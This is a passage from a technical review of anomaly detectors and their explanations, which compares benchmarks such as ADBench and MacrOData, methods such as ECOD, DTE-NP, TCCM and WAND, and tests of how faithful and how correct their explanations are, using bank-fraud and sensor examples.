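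In this design the tree makes the decisions, so its rules are a native explanation, and the flow only supplies training labels. If a bank kept using the flow to make decisions and showed analysts the tree's rules, Rudin's objection would apply, because the tree's rules might not reflect how the flow made its decisions. The bank would have to measure how often the two agree. When alarms are rare, agreement on flagged payments is more informative than overall agreement. If the flow flags 2% of payments, a tree that labels every payment normal agrees with it 98% of the time.

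Some methods explain anomalies without using the detector. Li and colleagues describe them in their survey as surrogates for an unavailable detector. COIN, for example, clusters the normal records near an anomaly and finds a straight boundary between each cluster and the anomaly. Its explanation is the set of features that matter most for these boundaries. This may well identify what is abnormal about the record, but the explanation would be the same whichever detector had flagged it, so it can't be used to find flaws in the detector.

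## What readable detectors cost in accuracy

A bank that wants a detector its analysts can read needs to know how many more frauds an unreadable one would catch. No benchmark measures this directly, because the largest and most recent comparison leaves out COPOD, ECOD and HBOS. But several studies together show where the loss of accuracy comes from and roughly how large it is.

### ADBench found no reliable winner

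In 2022, Han and colleagues published ADBench, which became the standard benchmark for anomaly detectors on tabular data. Its 14 unsupervised methods included COPOD, ECOD and HBOS, which were among the fastest because they treat each feature separately. Han and colleagues trained every method on 70% of each dataset, without removing the anomalies, and tested it on the other 30%.

No unsupervised method was significantly better than the rest over the 57 datasets. CBLOF, which sorts records into clusters and measures how far each one is from the large clusters, had the best average AUROC. The methods may not be equally accurate, since modest differences could go undetected with only 57 datasets. But in 2022 nobody had good reason to expect any particular unreadable detector to beat ECOD on a new table.

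Labels made more difference than the choice of detector. When the training data included labels for 1% of the anomalies, most methods designed for partly labelled data beat CBLOF, while most ordinary classifiers needed labels for 10% to do so.

Han and colleagues also made four types of artificial anomalies by fitting a model to the normal records of real datasets and then altering that model.

| Type of anomaly | How they made it | Best unsupervised method |
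|---|---|---|
| Local | Widened each cluster of normal records | LOF |
| Global | Drew values evenly from each feature's whole range, slightly widened | Nearest neighbours |
| Dependence | Removed all dependence between features | Nearest neighbours |
| Clustered | Moved whole clusters away from the normal ones | One-class support vector machine |

For the first three types, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that had some labels. A bank that knows what its frauds look like can therefore gain a lot by choosing a detector suited to them, though few banks know this in advance.

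### MacrOData

Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MACRODATA*, introduced a much larger benchmark, MacrOData, with 2,446 datasets in three groups:

- OddBench has 790 real tables in which one column marks some records as frauds, failures, defects or similar.
- OvRBench has 856 real tables made for classification. One class, usually the largest, counts as normal and records from the others are the anomalies.
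- SynBench has 800 artificial tables with known types of anomaly.

Most of the real tables come from an existing collection of 627 million tables from GitHub and the web. Ding and colleagues kept tables with at least 1,000 rows and three numeric columns, and dropped categorical columns. They also required a random forest trained with labels to reach an AUROC of 0.6, which removed tables whose remaining columns did not help identify the anomalies. For OddBench, they then checked 2,907 candidates by hand.

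Each detector learned from half of the normal records (one-class training) and was tested on the other half and all the anomalies. Ding and colleagues chose most of the 14 detectors by taking the top two from each of several earlier studies. COPOD, ECOD and HBOS did not qualify, so MacrOData has no results for them. It also has none for DIAD or any other fully readable detector.

Three of the 14 are neural networks pretrained, like TabPFN, on artificial datasets. For a new table, they need only some normal records as examples. FoMo-0D (2025) was trained on Gaussian mixtures, with anomalies drawn from the same clusters but with larger variances. OutFormer (2026) was also trained on data from copulas and causal networks. TabPFN-OD uses TabPFN to predict features from one another and averages the errors.

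The strongest classical detector was EGMM, an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures from 2013. It works as follows.

1. Draw several random samples of the training records.
2. Fit Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters to them.
3. Discard the mixtures that fit the left-out records badly.
4. Score a new record by its average log-likelihood under the remaining mixtures. A lower likelihood means a more anomalous record.

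The table shows the average AUROC rank (1 is best) for 11 of the 14 detectors across the 2,246 datasets whose test labels are public.

| Detector | Kind | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Pretrained | 5.62 | 6.15 | 3.30 |
| TabPFN-OD | Pretrained | 6.07 | 6.39 | 3.36 |
| FoMo-0D | Pretrained | 7.02 | 7.74 | 5.34 |
| EGMM | Classical | 5.73 | 5.66 | 3.09 |
| DTE-NP | Classical | 5.44 | 5.85 | 5.84 |
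| Nearest neighbours | Classical | 6.10 | 6.01 | 6.52 |
| LOF | Classical | 7.14 | 7.04 | 5.18 |
| Isolation Forest | Classical | 7.43 | 7.30 | 11.42 |
| DTE-C | Deep | 7.11 | 6.76 | 5.01 |
| NPT-AD | Deep | 10.33 | 10.57 | 13.55 |
| GOAD | Deep | 11.31 | 11.48 | 11.44 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are now the dominant approach. Their main result ranks detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is very similar to average precision. OutFormer has the best average rank over all three groups, at 4.84, but EGMM is close behind at 4.88. EGMM leads when detectors are ranked by AUROC, with 4.76 to OutFormer's 4.97.

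Much of OutFormer's strength comes from the artificial datasets. On the 1,446 real datasets in the table, the three detectors are about equally good, with average AUROC ranks of 5.65 for DTE-NP, 5.69 for EGMM and 5.90 for OutFormer. SynBench uses the same three kinds of artificial data that OutFormer learned from, and all four of OutFormer's designers also worked on MacrOData, so its results on the artificial datasets are a poor guide to how it would do on a bank's payments. OutFormer does have the practical advantages of being fast and needing no tuning.

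(The overall Elo ratings are best ignored. They are almost identical to the ratings for SynBench alone, apparently because each dataset updates the rating in turn and the artificial ones came last. The OvRBench results for DTE-C also nearly match those of another deep detector, ICL, in every figure, which looks like a copying error.)

In OutFormer's own paper, *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the detector also had the best average rank on ADBench, 4.02 out of twelve, ahead of TabPFN-OD at 4.74 and nearest neighbours at 5.05. The p-values in the paper's table are 0.12 against TabPFN-OD and 0.06 against both nearest neighbours and DTE-NP, all above its significance threshold of 0.05, although the paper describes OutFormer as significantly better than every rival on ADBench. OutFormer beat nearest neighbours on 49% of the datasets, lost on 32% and tied on the rest.

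### DTE-NP is a nearest-neighbour method

DTE-NP is the nonparametric version of diffusion time estimation (DTE), which scores a record by how much noise would turn a normal record into it. It is regarded as a deep method because it comes from research on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Two other versions of DTE train a neural network to estimate the amount of noise, but DTE-NP has no network. Ding and colleagues show what it computes instead.

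Suppose that record *x* is one of the training records *x*₀ plus normally distributed noise with variance *σ*² in each of *d* features. If every training record and every variance is equally likely beforehand, the probability of a given variance is proportional to

*σ*^(−*d*) Σ exp(−‖*x* − *x*₀‖² / 2*σ*²),

where the sum covers all training records. Distant records add almost nothing to this sum, so DTE-NP replaces it with a single term that uses *m*, the average squared distance to the *k* nearest training records:

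*σ*^(−*d*) exp(−*m* / 2*σ*²).

This expression is highest when *σ*² = *m*/*d*. DTE-NP uses the average variance as its score, which is also proportional to *m* (it is *m*/(*d* − 4) if there are more than four features). Ranking records by estimated noise therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average squared distance to their nearest neighbours. The usual nearest-neighbour detector, which dates from 2000, differs only in using the distance to the *k*-th neighbour instead of an average.

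### What this implies about ADBench

Ding and colleagues use this result to criticise ADBench. DTE-NP, nearest neighbours and FoMo-0D all do well on it. DTE-NP assumes that anomalies are normal records with noise in every feature, and FoMo-0D learned from similar anomalies. Ding and colleagues therefore infer that ADBench contains mostly *global* anomalies, which are far from all normal records in many features at once.

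The inference is plausible but indirect, since Ding and colleagues didn't examine the anomalies themselves. In the tests by Han and colleagues, nearest neighbours was the best method for both global and dependence anomalies, so its success doesn't show which type ADBench contains. The OutFormer paper provides better evidence. A model trained only on Gaussian mixtures scored 0.920 on ADBench. Adding the other kinds of artificial data raised the score only to 0.926 with a training schedule that adjusted the mix of datasets as the model learned, and lowered it to 0.898 without that schedule. Training on other kinds of anomalies would probably have helped more if ADBench contained many of them.

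Other objections concern ADBench's choice of datasets. Some are near-duplicates, such as two versions of the same satellite data. Nearly half have fewer than 20 features. Some datasets are so easy that most detectors exceed an AUROC of 0.9, while others are so hard that most detectors do little better than guessing. The wine dataset has only ten anomalies, so a single one can change the result noticeably.

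ECOD, a readable detector that scores each feature separately, easily finds records with extreme values in many features. If ADBench has too many such records, its results understate how much accuracy a bank would lose by scoring features this way.

### How readable is a distance?

TCCM's designers, Li and colleagues, criticise DTE-NP for its "poor explainability". But the average squared distance is a sum over features, so it has an exact native explanation. Feature *j* contributes

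(1/*k*) Σ (*x*ⱼ − *n*ⱼ)²,

where the sum covers the *k* neighbours and *n*ⱼ is a neighbour's value.

Suppose a payment has a standardised amount of 2.0 and a standardised distance from home of 0.5. Its two nearest neighbours among past payments are at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.8). The amount contributes (1.5² + 1.7²)/2, or 2.57, and the distance contributes (0.1² + 1.3²)/2, or 0.85. The score is their sum, 3.42, and three quarters of it comes from the amount. An analyst can look up the two past payments and see that both were much smaller.

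Even an ordinary value can add to the score, because each term equals the squared difference from the neighbours' average plus the spread of the neighbours' values. For the distance, this spread accounts for 0.36 of the 0.85. The analyst can allow for this with two features, but with 500, many such small terms can make up most of the score.

The explanation can also be wrong about which feature is at fault. The normal records closest to the faulty pump reading (3, 0, 0) lie near (2.45, 0.82, 0.82), the point the autoencoder produced, so the broken current sensor again gets only about 18% of the blame. A distance score passes the faithfulness test and a person can check it, but it smears blame across the features just as an autoencoder does.

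This detector is also harder to review as a whole than ECOD, because it consists of the entire table of past payments and has no curves or rules to inspect before the bank starts using it. EGMM has fewer parts, but each is harder to check. An analyst would have to understand several mixtures, each of which may place the same payment in a different cluster.

### TCCM against 44 other detectors

Li and colleagues compared TCCM with 21 classical and 23 deep detectors on 47 of ADBench's datasets, leaving out the ten that Han and colleagues had made from images and text. They used one-class training and ran each experiment five times. TCCM had the best average rank, 5.7 by AUROC and 5.8 by the area under the precision-recall curve.

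The next three places went to DTE-NP, LUNAR and kernel density estimation. Li and colleagues count DTE-NP among the deep methods, although it has no neural network. LUNAR's network takes only the distances from a record to its nearest neighbours as input. Kernel density estimation is a classical method that places a small bump on every training record and adds them up. All three score a record by comparing it with stored normal records. ECOD and HBOS were also tested, but neither reached the top four.

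TCCM's lead over DTE-NP depends on the small datasets. When Li and colleagues divided the datasets by size, DTE-NP had the better average AUROC rank in three of the four groups.

| Datasets | TCCM | DTE-NP |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, 1,000 to 10,000 records | 6.80 | 6.20 |
| Large, over 10,000 records | 7.36 | 6.36 |
| More than 50 features | 4.89 | 4.44 |

TCCM came first on the twelve datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, with an average rank of 4.42. Its clearest advantage is speed. It scored the census table in a few seconds, while DTE-NP took more than 13 hours. A bank that must approve card payments while the customer waits may therefore have to use a network, even if it is no more accurate.

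### The cost of scoring each feature separately

A detector that scores each feature separately and adds up the scores can miss an anomaly when no single value is extreme, or when many ordinary values outweigh one extreme value.

A test in the OutFormer paper isolates the first problem. Ding and colleagues generated artificial datasets with five kinds of anomaly and trained one version of FoMo-0D on each kind. The table gives average AUROCs.

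| Anomaly | Isolation Forest | Nearest neighbours | FoMo-0D trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken dependence between features | 0.677 | 0.849 | 0.994 |
| Some percentiles shifted | 0.776 | 0.890 | 0.923 |
| Larger variance in some features | 0.742 | 0.864 | 0.941 |
| Broken or reversed cause and effect | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Measurement error that affects later variables | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.976 |

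The network had the advantage of training on the kind of anomaly it would face, but the gap of 0.32 in the first row still shows how much information the dependence between features can hold. Isolation Forest detects a little of this dependence by combining cuts on different features, whereas ECOD would detect almost none. One way to create these anomalies is to replace a value with the one at the opposite percentile, such as the 20th with the 80th. Each column keeps the same mix of values, so each feature adds as much on average to an anomaly's score as to a normal record's, and ECOD's AUROC would be close to 0.5.

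Shifted-percentile anomalies may be nearly as hard for ECOD to detect. SynBench's published settings put the altered values between the 10th and 30th percentiles or between the 70th and 90th, although Ding and colleagues describe these anomalies as extremes. ECOD gives values in those ranges slightly less than the average score.

Detectors that look at single features seem to find real anomalies more easily than artificial ones. In MacrOData, Isolation Forest's average rank was about 11.4 on the artificial tables but 7.4 on the real ones. This suggests that real frauds and faults more often involve unusual values in single features, though nobody has measured how often.

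The second problem is that adding features dilutes the effect of a single extreme value on the total score. In PyOD's version of ECOD, an ordinary value adds 1.69 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of 1,000 values adds 6.91, or 5.22 more than average. In a table with five independent features, a record with one such value and nothing else unusual outscores a random normal record about 96% of the time. With 30 features, random variation in the other 29 terms lowers this to about 75%. The extreme value still stands out in the explanation, so an analyst could find it easily by sorting alarms by their largest term instead of their total.

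### The cost of tuning without labels

Deep detectors did poorly in MacrOData partly because Ding and colleagues averaged each one's results over five random combinations of settings. GOAD, for example, has 288 possible combinations, many of which may be bad. Classical detectors have far fewer. EGMM has four, and Ding and colleagues tried them all.

The averages show what to expect from settings chosen at random, so they don't measure what a well-tuned network can do. Ding and colleagues respond that trying more combinations would reveal even greater sensitivity. That may be true, but the average could still rise. A bank without fraud labels can't tell which combination is best, so the average is a better guide to what it would get than the best result. Deep detectors came somewhat closer to classical ones on tables with more than 100 features, where their average rank was 8.74 against 7.04,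 than on smaller tables, where it was 9.46 against 6.85.

Nearest-neighbour methods are also sensitive to the number of neighbours. On ADBench, DTE-NP had an average rank of 7.6 among about 30 detectors with the recommended five neighbours, but 9.1 when its results were averaged over several neighbour counts. The standard nearest-neighbour detector went from 9.0 to 11.1.

Li and colleagues left the 44 rivals at their default settings but chose TCCM's training length separately for each dataset. They did this without labels, by looking for the length that best separated the highest scores from the rest. A bank could legitimately do the same, but the rivals weren't tuned for each dataset, so some of TCCM's lead may come from tuning.

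COPOD and ECOD have no settings to tune. Pretrained detectors don't either, which removes one of the main practical advantages that simple detectors had over neural networks.

### The cost of contaminated training data

MacrOData and the TCCM comparison both assume that the training data contains no anomalies. This favours detectors that compare a record with its neighbours, because a past fraud left in the training data can make a similar new one look normal.

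Suppose a gang makes seven identical payments, larger than any others, and six of them are in the training data. The seventh payment's five nearest neighbours are at a distance of zero, so DTE-NP gives it the lowest possible score, zero, and loses all of the signal from the amount. In a table of 1,000 payments, ECOD counts seven at least as large, so the amount adds 4.96 to the score. That is about a quarter less than the 6.91 that a single payment of this size would have added.

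Real frauds are rarely identical, so the effect is usually milder. Li and colleagues tested it by gradually adding anomalies to the training data of TCCM and ten of the best competing detectors, up to the share of anomalies naturally found in each dataset. Most detectors, including TCCM, became less accurate, some substantially, but TCCM lost little accuracy on several datasets.

Differences between benchmarks fit this pattern. CBLOF and Isolation Forest were the top two unsupervised methods in ADBench, where the training data contained anomalies. In MacrOData, where the training data was clean, they came tenth and eleventh of 14 by AUROC, well behind nearest neighbours. In the DIAD test, which used unlabelled data, nearest neighbours averaged 0.706 and COPOD averaged 0.810. The benchmarks use different datasets, so contamination is probably not the only reason for these differences. But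 a bank that can't clean its training data should give little weight to a ranking based on clean training data.

### Images, sound and text

Deep learning has a much clearer advantage when the data isn't a table. A column such as "amount" means the same thing in every row, but a pixel that shows a screw in one image may show the metal beside it in the next if the camera moves slightly. Each pixel in a scratch may also have a brightness that is common for that pixel, so that only the pattern the pixels form is unusual.

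Per-feature scoring would have trouble detecting the scratch even if every pixel in it were extreme. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features. If the pixels were independent, ECOD's total score would have a standard deviation of 224 across normal photographs. A scratch of 30 pixels, each the brightest of 1,000 values, would add only about 157. Real pixels brighten and darken together, so the total varies far more than that between normal photographs, and this variation would hide the scratch.

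Sound recordings have the same problem, because a word or a rattle can begin at any moment. Raw text has no numeric columns.

A neural network that treats pixels like the columns of a table doesn't solve this. TCCM treats them this way, and its AUROC for telling a handwritten 7 from a 1 was only 0.76. Networks designed for images detect the same shapes anywhere in a picture, and those designed for text use word order. Han and colleagues therefore used such networks, pretrained on large collections, to turn each image or text passage in ADBench into a list of numbers. They note that earlier work got better results this way than with raw features.

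The network turns the picture into a list of useful numbers, which a simple, classical detector can then score. FoMo-0D did worse relative to nearest neighbours when the image and text datasets were included.

ECOD can also run on such a list, and the method would still be transparent because its terms would add up exactly. But telling a factory inspector that the 212th of 512 numbers is unusually high doesn't help, since nobody knows what that number represents.

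### How large the gap is

Readable detectors lose almost no accuracy on real tabular data when the training data is unlabelled. COPOD's average AUROC was about 0.015 higher than Isolation Forest's in the COPOD paper and 0.002 lower in the test of DIAD, where DIAD scored slightly higher than both.

With clean training data, how much less accurate a readable detector is depends on what counts as readable. If a bank accepts a comparison with a few past payments as an explanation, it loses almost no accuracy, since DTE-NP, which can be explained this way, had the best average AUROC rank on MacrOData's real tables.

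How much accuracy is lost by scoring each feature separately can only be estimated indirectly. The nearest substitute in MacrOData for detectors that do this is Isolation Forest, which splits on one feature at a time. Ding and colleagues report that on OddBench, the error (1 minus the AUROC) of the best detector on each dataset was on average 50% lower than Isolation Forest's and 37% lower than OutFormer's. If the best detector on a dataset has an AUROC of 0.90, this corresponds to roughly 0.80 for Isolation Forest and 0.84 for OutFormer. On OvRBench, the same calculation gives 0.84 and 0.86. Isolation Forest's AUROC would then be about 0.02 to 0.04 lower than OutFormer's, though ECOD could well lose more than Isolation Forest because it ignores combinations of features altogether.

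If the anomalies are only unusual combinations of normal values, the accuracy gap can be almost as large as possible. A network trained to find them reached 0.994, while ECOD would perform close to chance. At the same bank, the gap could be nearly zero for stolen cards used to buy expensive goods and almost 0.5 for thieves who keep every value within the customer's normal range.

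## Which explanations are better when measured

A bank might accept a slightly less accurate detector if its explanations were better. Researchers test explanations in three main ways. They plant anomalies with known causes, replace the features an explanation names to see how the anomaly score changes, or compare explanations with one another. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

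### Planted anomalies

In the most direct test, a researcher alters a few known features of normal records and checks whether an explanation ranks those features above the others. The usual measure is *attribution AUROC*. Suppose a record has 100 features, three of them altered. At an attribution AUROC of 0.98, about two of the 97 unaltered features rank above a typical altered one. At 0.89 about 11 do, and at 0.66 about 33 do, too many for an analyst to check.

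This test measures whether an explanation is correct, not whether it is faithful to the model. The German research centre DFKI points out that tests of this kind assume an accurate model decides for the intended reasons, which it may not. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) compared LIME and SHAP explanations of an image detector with the real defects and found that the detector had flagged some anomalies for incorrect reasons, so a faithful explanation of those alarms would fail the test.

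The result also depends on how researchers create the anomalies. For example, TCCM's near-perfect result came from data with independent features, where smearing was unlikely.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces features one at a time with an ordinary value, usually the column's median, starting with the feature that has the largest share, and rescores the record after each replacement. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a record made only of medians and restores the actual values in the same order. The final figure is the average score during insertion minus the average score during deletion, both divided by the record's original score. A random order gives about 0, and the highest possible value is 1.

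The payment that scored 10.13 is a useful check because its explanation is known to be exact. PyOD's version of ECOD adds 5.30 for the amount, 3.91 for the day's spending and 0.92 for the distance. A feature at its median adds 0.69.

| Features replaced or restored | Score after deletion | Score after insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.13 | 2.08 |
| Amount | 5.52 | 6.68 |
| Amount and day's spending | 2.30 | 9.90 |
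| All three | 2.08 | 10.13 |

The deletion curve averages 0.46 of the original score and the insertion curve 0.75, so the faithfulness is only 0.29. No other order of the three features would give a higher figure. If all the features contributed equally, an exact explanation would get zero. The figure therefore depends on how concentrated a detector's scores are in a few features, and comparing it between detectors can be misleading.

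The replacement value matters too, for the same reasons that background data matters in SHAP. In an early version of the test, Antwarg and colleagues replaced the top features with means, predicted values or random values. Replacing the features SHAP chose lowered an autoencoder's error more than replacing features chosen by LIME or at random.

### Agreement between methods

When nobody knows the correct explanation, researchers often compare explanations with each other, as the Leiden thesis on TCCM did. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, 2021) used SHAP to explain an autoencoder's and an Isolation Forest's results for a single transaction. The two lists of top ten features had five in common. The detectors may have used different features, but explanations of a single model can also differ. In one example from *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate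 Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), four methods produce four different attributions for the same diabetes prediction.

Checking whether two explanations agree doesn't show whether either is right. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients agree on the pump, but both miss the stuck sensor.

These tests also don't show whether an explanation helps anyone. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, 2024) found no evidence that the tested explanations were useful in their intended setting, although earlier work with a different experimental design had reached a very different conclusion.

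### How WAND scores a record

Diop applied all three tests to WAND, a detector from September 2026 that looks for anomalies along random directions. A direction is a list of weights, one per feature, whose squares add up to 1.

1. Draw 1,024 random directions, and add one direction for each single feature.
2. In each direction, multiply every record's values by the weights and add up the results, which gives one number per record.
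3. Measure how far each number is from the median of these numbers, in units of their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from that median.
4. Subtract a limit that grows slowly with the number of records *n*. It is √(2 log *n*) + log 2/√(2 log *n*), or 3.90 for 1,000 records. What remains above zero is the record's *excess*.
5. Average the excesses over the directions. Directions count for more if some record stands out further than in artificial normal data with the same covariance.
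6. Do this separately for the random directions and the single features, scale both results to a maximum of 1, and add a quarter of the second to the first.

A second measure, based on the gaps between neighbouring records along a direction, detects records that lie between two clusters. WAND uses whichever measure is larger and averages the results of three runs.

The record with one hot thermometer (1.5) and one cold one (−1.5) shows why directions help. Each reading alone is 2.2 MADs from its median, which is below the limit. Along the direction (0.71, −0.71), which compares the two readings, the record is 14 MADs from the median, an excess of about 10. With only two features, about a third of all directions put this record over the limit.

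Diop calls the directions that expose a record its *witnesses* and derives the explanation from them. Feature *j* gets a share proportional to

Σₖ *γ*ₖ |*u*ₖⱼ| |*x*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ|,

where *γ*ₖ is the record's weighted excess in direction *k*, *u*ₖⱼ is the feature's weight in that direction and *m*ⱼ is the feature's median. A second version multiplies the distance from the median by the derivative of the score.

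WAND computes the excesses while scoring, but a separate formula turns them into shares, and the shares don't add up to the score. In this respect, WAND's attribution is closer to DIFFI's credits for Isolation Forest than to ECOD's terms, although Diop describes the attribution as built in and exact.

Like SHAP, both versions also assign zero attribution to a feature at its median, whatever the directions, so they would again fail to attribute any of the anomaly to the pump's stuck sensor.

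The WAND paper proves that enough random directions will give every sufficiently clear anomaly a witness, meaning a direction that exposes the anomaly and so explains it. But the number needed grows very fast with the number of features. If a direction had to lie within 30 degrees of one particular line to expose an anomaly, fewer than one random direction in a billion would qualify in a table with 30 features. Diop acknowledges that the guarantee means little for tables with many features and relies on experiments for those. The experiments used 1,024 directions for every table, with up to 1,555 features.

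### How well WAND detects anomalies

Diop compared WAND with 16 other detectors on 47 ADBench datasets, using unsupervised training and no tuning for individual datasets. Slow detectors have no results for the largest datasets, so the table also gives averages for the 22 datasets that every detector completed.

| Detector | Average rank | Average AUROC | Average AUROC on the 22 shared datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
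| WAND | 5.64 | 0.777 | 0.755 |
| Isolation Forest | 6.04 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| INNE (nearest-neighbour ensemble) | 6.71 | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| COPOD | 7.23 | 0.748 | 0.710 |
| HBOS | 7.40 | 0.743 | 0.719 |
| PIDForest | 7.43 | 0.750 | 0.721 |
| Nearest neighbours | 7.54 | 0.729 | 0.737 |
| ECOD | 7.79 | 0.744 | 0.699 |
| PCA | 7.81 | 0.741 | 0.706 |
| Kernel density estimation | 8.69 | 0.708 | 0.742 |
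| One-class support vector machine | 8.80 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| LOF | 10.11 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

The other five detectors had average ranks between 8.65 and 11.57. A difference in rank has to reach 3.60 to be statistically significant, so WAND clearly beat only LOF and four of those five. ECOD was 0.056 behind WAND on the shared datasets, a larger gap than the one between their averages in the middle column.

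WAND's ability to use combinations of features doesn't always help. On Wilt, the dataset of diseased trees with an unusual pattern of dependence, its AUROC was 0.427, worse than guessing. Most of WAND's components also add little accuracy. In a test that added one component at a time, random directions with the MAD limit reached 0.750, and the full detector reached 0.756.

Diop also trained three neural networks on the same contaminated data for 16 of the datasets. WAND and a variational autoencoder both averaged 0.821, Deep SVDD 0.798 and an ordinary autoencoder 0.790. Isolation Forest scored highest, at 0.854.

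The WAND paper states that none of these networks has a native explanation. But an autoencoder computes an error for every feature, and Diop didn't test how good those errors are as explanations.

### WAND's explanations against the others

Diop planted anomalies by generating strongly correlated normal records with 50, 100 or 200 features and altering three or six features in some of them. The altered features were shifted separately in the marginal anomalies and together in the dependence anomalies, in the combination that normally varies least. The deletion and insertion test used real anomalies from 33 ADBench datasets.

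| Explanation | Detector explained | Attribution AUROC, marginal | Attribution AUROC, dependence | Faithfulness on real data | Extra queries per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, witnesses | WAND | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0 |
| WAND, derivatives | WAND | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0 |
| ECOD's terms | ECOD | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 | 0 |
| SHAP | WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 | 9,745 |
| LIME | WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 600 |
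| Isolation Forest's cuts | Isolation Forest | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 | 0 |

On marginal anomalies, ECOD's simple counts were almost as correct as WAND's shares and clearly better than SHAP. If three of 100 features were altered, about three unaltered features would rank above a typical altered one in ECOD's list, compared with about 11 in SHAP's.

Diop calls the dependence anomalies the decisive case, because ECOD's detection AUROC fell to 0.53 there while WAND's was 0.91. An analyst using ECOD would rarely see these records. But WAND's advantage is much more in finding them than in explaining them. Even WAND's better version would rank about 31 unaltered features above a typical altered one, and ECOD's terms did about as well as SHAP. One reason may be that WAND's formula multiplies by each feature's distance from the median, which hardly singles out the altered features if their values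 are ordinary.

#### Is the comparison fair?

The native methods explain their own detectors, while SHAP and LIME are both used to explain WAND. This is acceptable for planted anomalies because the altered features are the same whichever detector is used. However, the table has no result for SHAP on an autoencoder, the combination that a bank with a deep detector would use.

For faithfulness, only the rows that explain WAND can be compared with each other. A record made of medians still has a substantial ECOD score, whereas WAND's score can drop to zero once a record is within the limit in every direction, so WAND's explanations have much more room to score well. The exact explanation of the payment above also got 0.29, so ECOD's 0.290 isn't necessarily a sign, as Diop takes it to be, that single-feature explanations don't carry over to real anomalies.

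Among the rows that do explain WAND, its witnesses beat SHAP on 28 of the 33 datasets. However, the test replaces values with medians, and WAND's formulas measure every feature from its median. A feature already at its median can't affect the test, and WAND automatically ranks it last. SHAP gets this advantage only if its background consists of medians. In tests by Tritscher and colleagues, SHAP's results changed greatly with the background, so the choice of reference could explain much of WAND's 0.11 lead. Diop didn't try other replacement values and says that doing so would strengthen the conclusions. Diop also accepts that the test on real data shows only consistency with WAND's own score.

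The planted anomalies avoid the problem of replacement values, but they would also suit an explanation that only listed each feature's distance from its median. The comparison does not include such a list, so it is hard to tell how much the directions contribute. WAND's two versions agree well (average rank correlation 0.80), but some of this agreement is automatic because both multiply by the same distance.

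SHAP and LIME may also have performed worse because they had too few queries. SHAP's software recommends 2,248 feature sets for a record with 100 features, so 9,745 queries allow only about four background records per set. LIME had only 600 queries to fit a model with up to 200 coefficients. SHAP's running time matters less here than its number of queries suggests, since it took 230 milliseconds per record, or 46 seconds for the bank's 200 daily alerts.

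Isolation Forest's result is the easiest to explain. Diop credited each cut on a record's path, giving the first cut the most credit. But every record passes through the first cut of every tree, so the largest credits are the same for all records and can't show what is unusual about any of them. Diop calls this the simplest way to read a forest and acknowledges not testing DIFFI.

#### From features to pixels

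WAND can also explain images whose features have no names. Diop used a pretrained network to turn each bird photograph into 512 numbers, with sparrows as the normal birds, then traced WAND's score back through the network to the pixels. For a pelican, a frigatebird and a mallard, the highlighted pixels were mostly on the body and bill. An inspector could use such a picture, but Diop shows only examples and doesn't measure how often the highlighted pixels are right.

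### A masked autoencoder that listens to a wood planer

An autoencoder's own errors and several post-hoc methods can explain the same alarm, so they can be compared directly. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, using recordings of an industrial wood planer. They cut about 21 hours of sound into ten-second clips and turned each clip into a picture of loudness by time and pitch. They trained the networks only on normal clips. The test set had 3,235 clips, 105 of them with a broken, stuck or uneven board.

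One network was an ordinary autoencoder. The other was a *masked* autoencoder, trained to fill in small hidden patches that covered 30% of each training picture. It can't do this by copying its input, so it has to learn what normally surrounds a sound. Over five training runs, AUROC averaged 0.885 for the ordinary network and 0.864 for the masked one. Results varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, so the masked network's slightly lower average may be due to chance.

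In 46 clips where the fault was clear, experts then marked the seconds in which they could hear it. Elrashid and colleagues checked whether the peaks of six kinds of explanation fell within those seconds. The masked network did better than the ordinary one with all six. Its best F-score was 0.63, with saliency. The ordinary network's best was 0.55, with its own reconstruction errors, so no post-hoc method improved on its native explanation. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each uses the threshold that worked best on the same 46 clips.

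The masked network's explanations were also more faithful, and its reconstruction errors did best when only the strongest peaks counted. But this test has the same flaw as the one for WAND. It replaces the highlighted sounds with the network's own reconstruction and measures how much the total error falls, which favors an explanation based on the difference between the original sounds and the reconstruction.

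In the pump record (3, 0, 0), the current sensor is broken. Replacing its reading with the reconstructed 2.45 lowers the total error by 33%. Replacing the correct temperature reading with its reconstructed 0.82 lowers the error by 45%, and replacing both healthy readings lowers it by 97%. By this measure, an explanation that spreads the blame to healthy sensors would count as more faithful than one that identifies the broken sensor. The experts' marks are better evidence for masked training, although they only test whether an explanation finds the right moment, not the right cause.

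### SHAD and the search for the faulty component

Data centres pose a harder problem, because a server can report hundreds of measurements every minute. In October 2026, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues published a benchmark for this, called SHAD, in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*. It contains 215 recordings of a cloud storage system, each of which tracks 171 measurements over about 17 hours. They caused disk, server and software failures on purpose and labelled the measurements that belonged to the failed component.

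One study tested 18 detectors, then took three of the strongest, which were based on reconstructing the data, forecasting it and clustering. For each, it ranked the 171 measurements by their contribution to the anomaly score. The rankings were only slightly better than random. They were worst for disk failures, which affected between 4 and 12 measurements on average. They were best for simultaneous software failures, but those affected about 140 of the 171 measurements, so a random guess would be right about 80% of the time.

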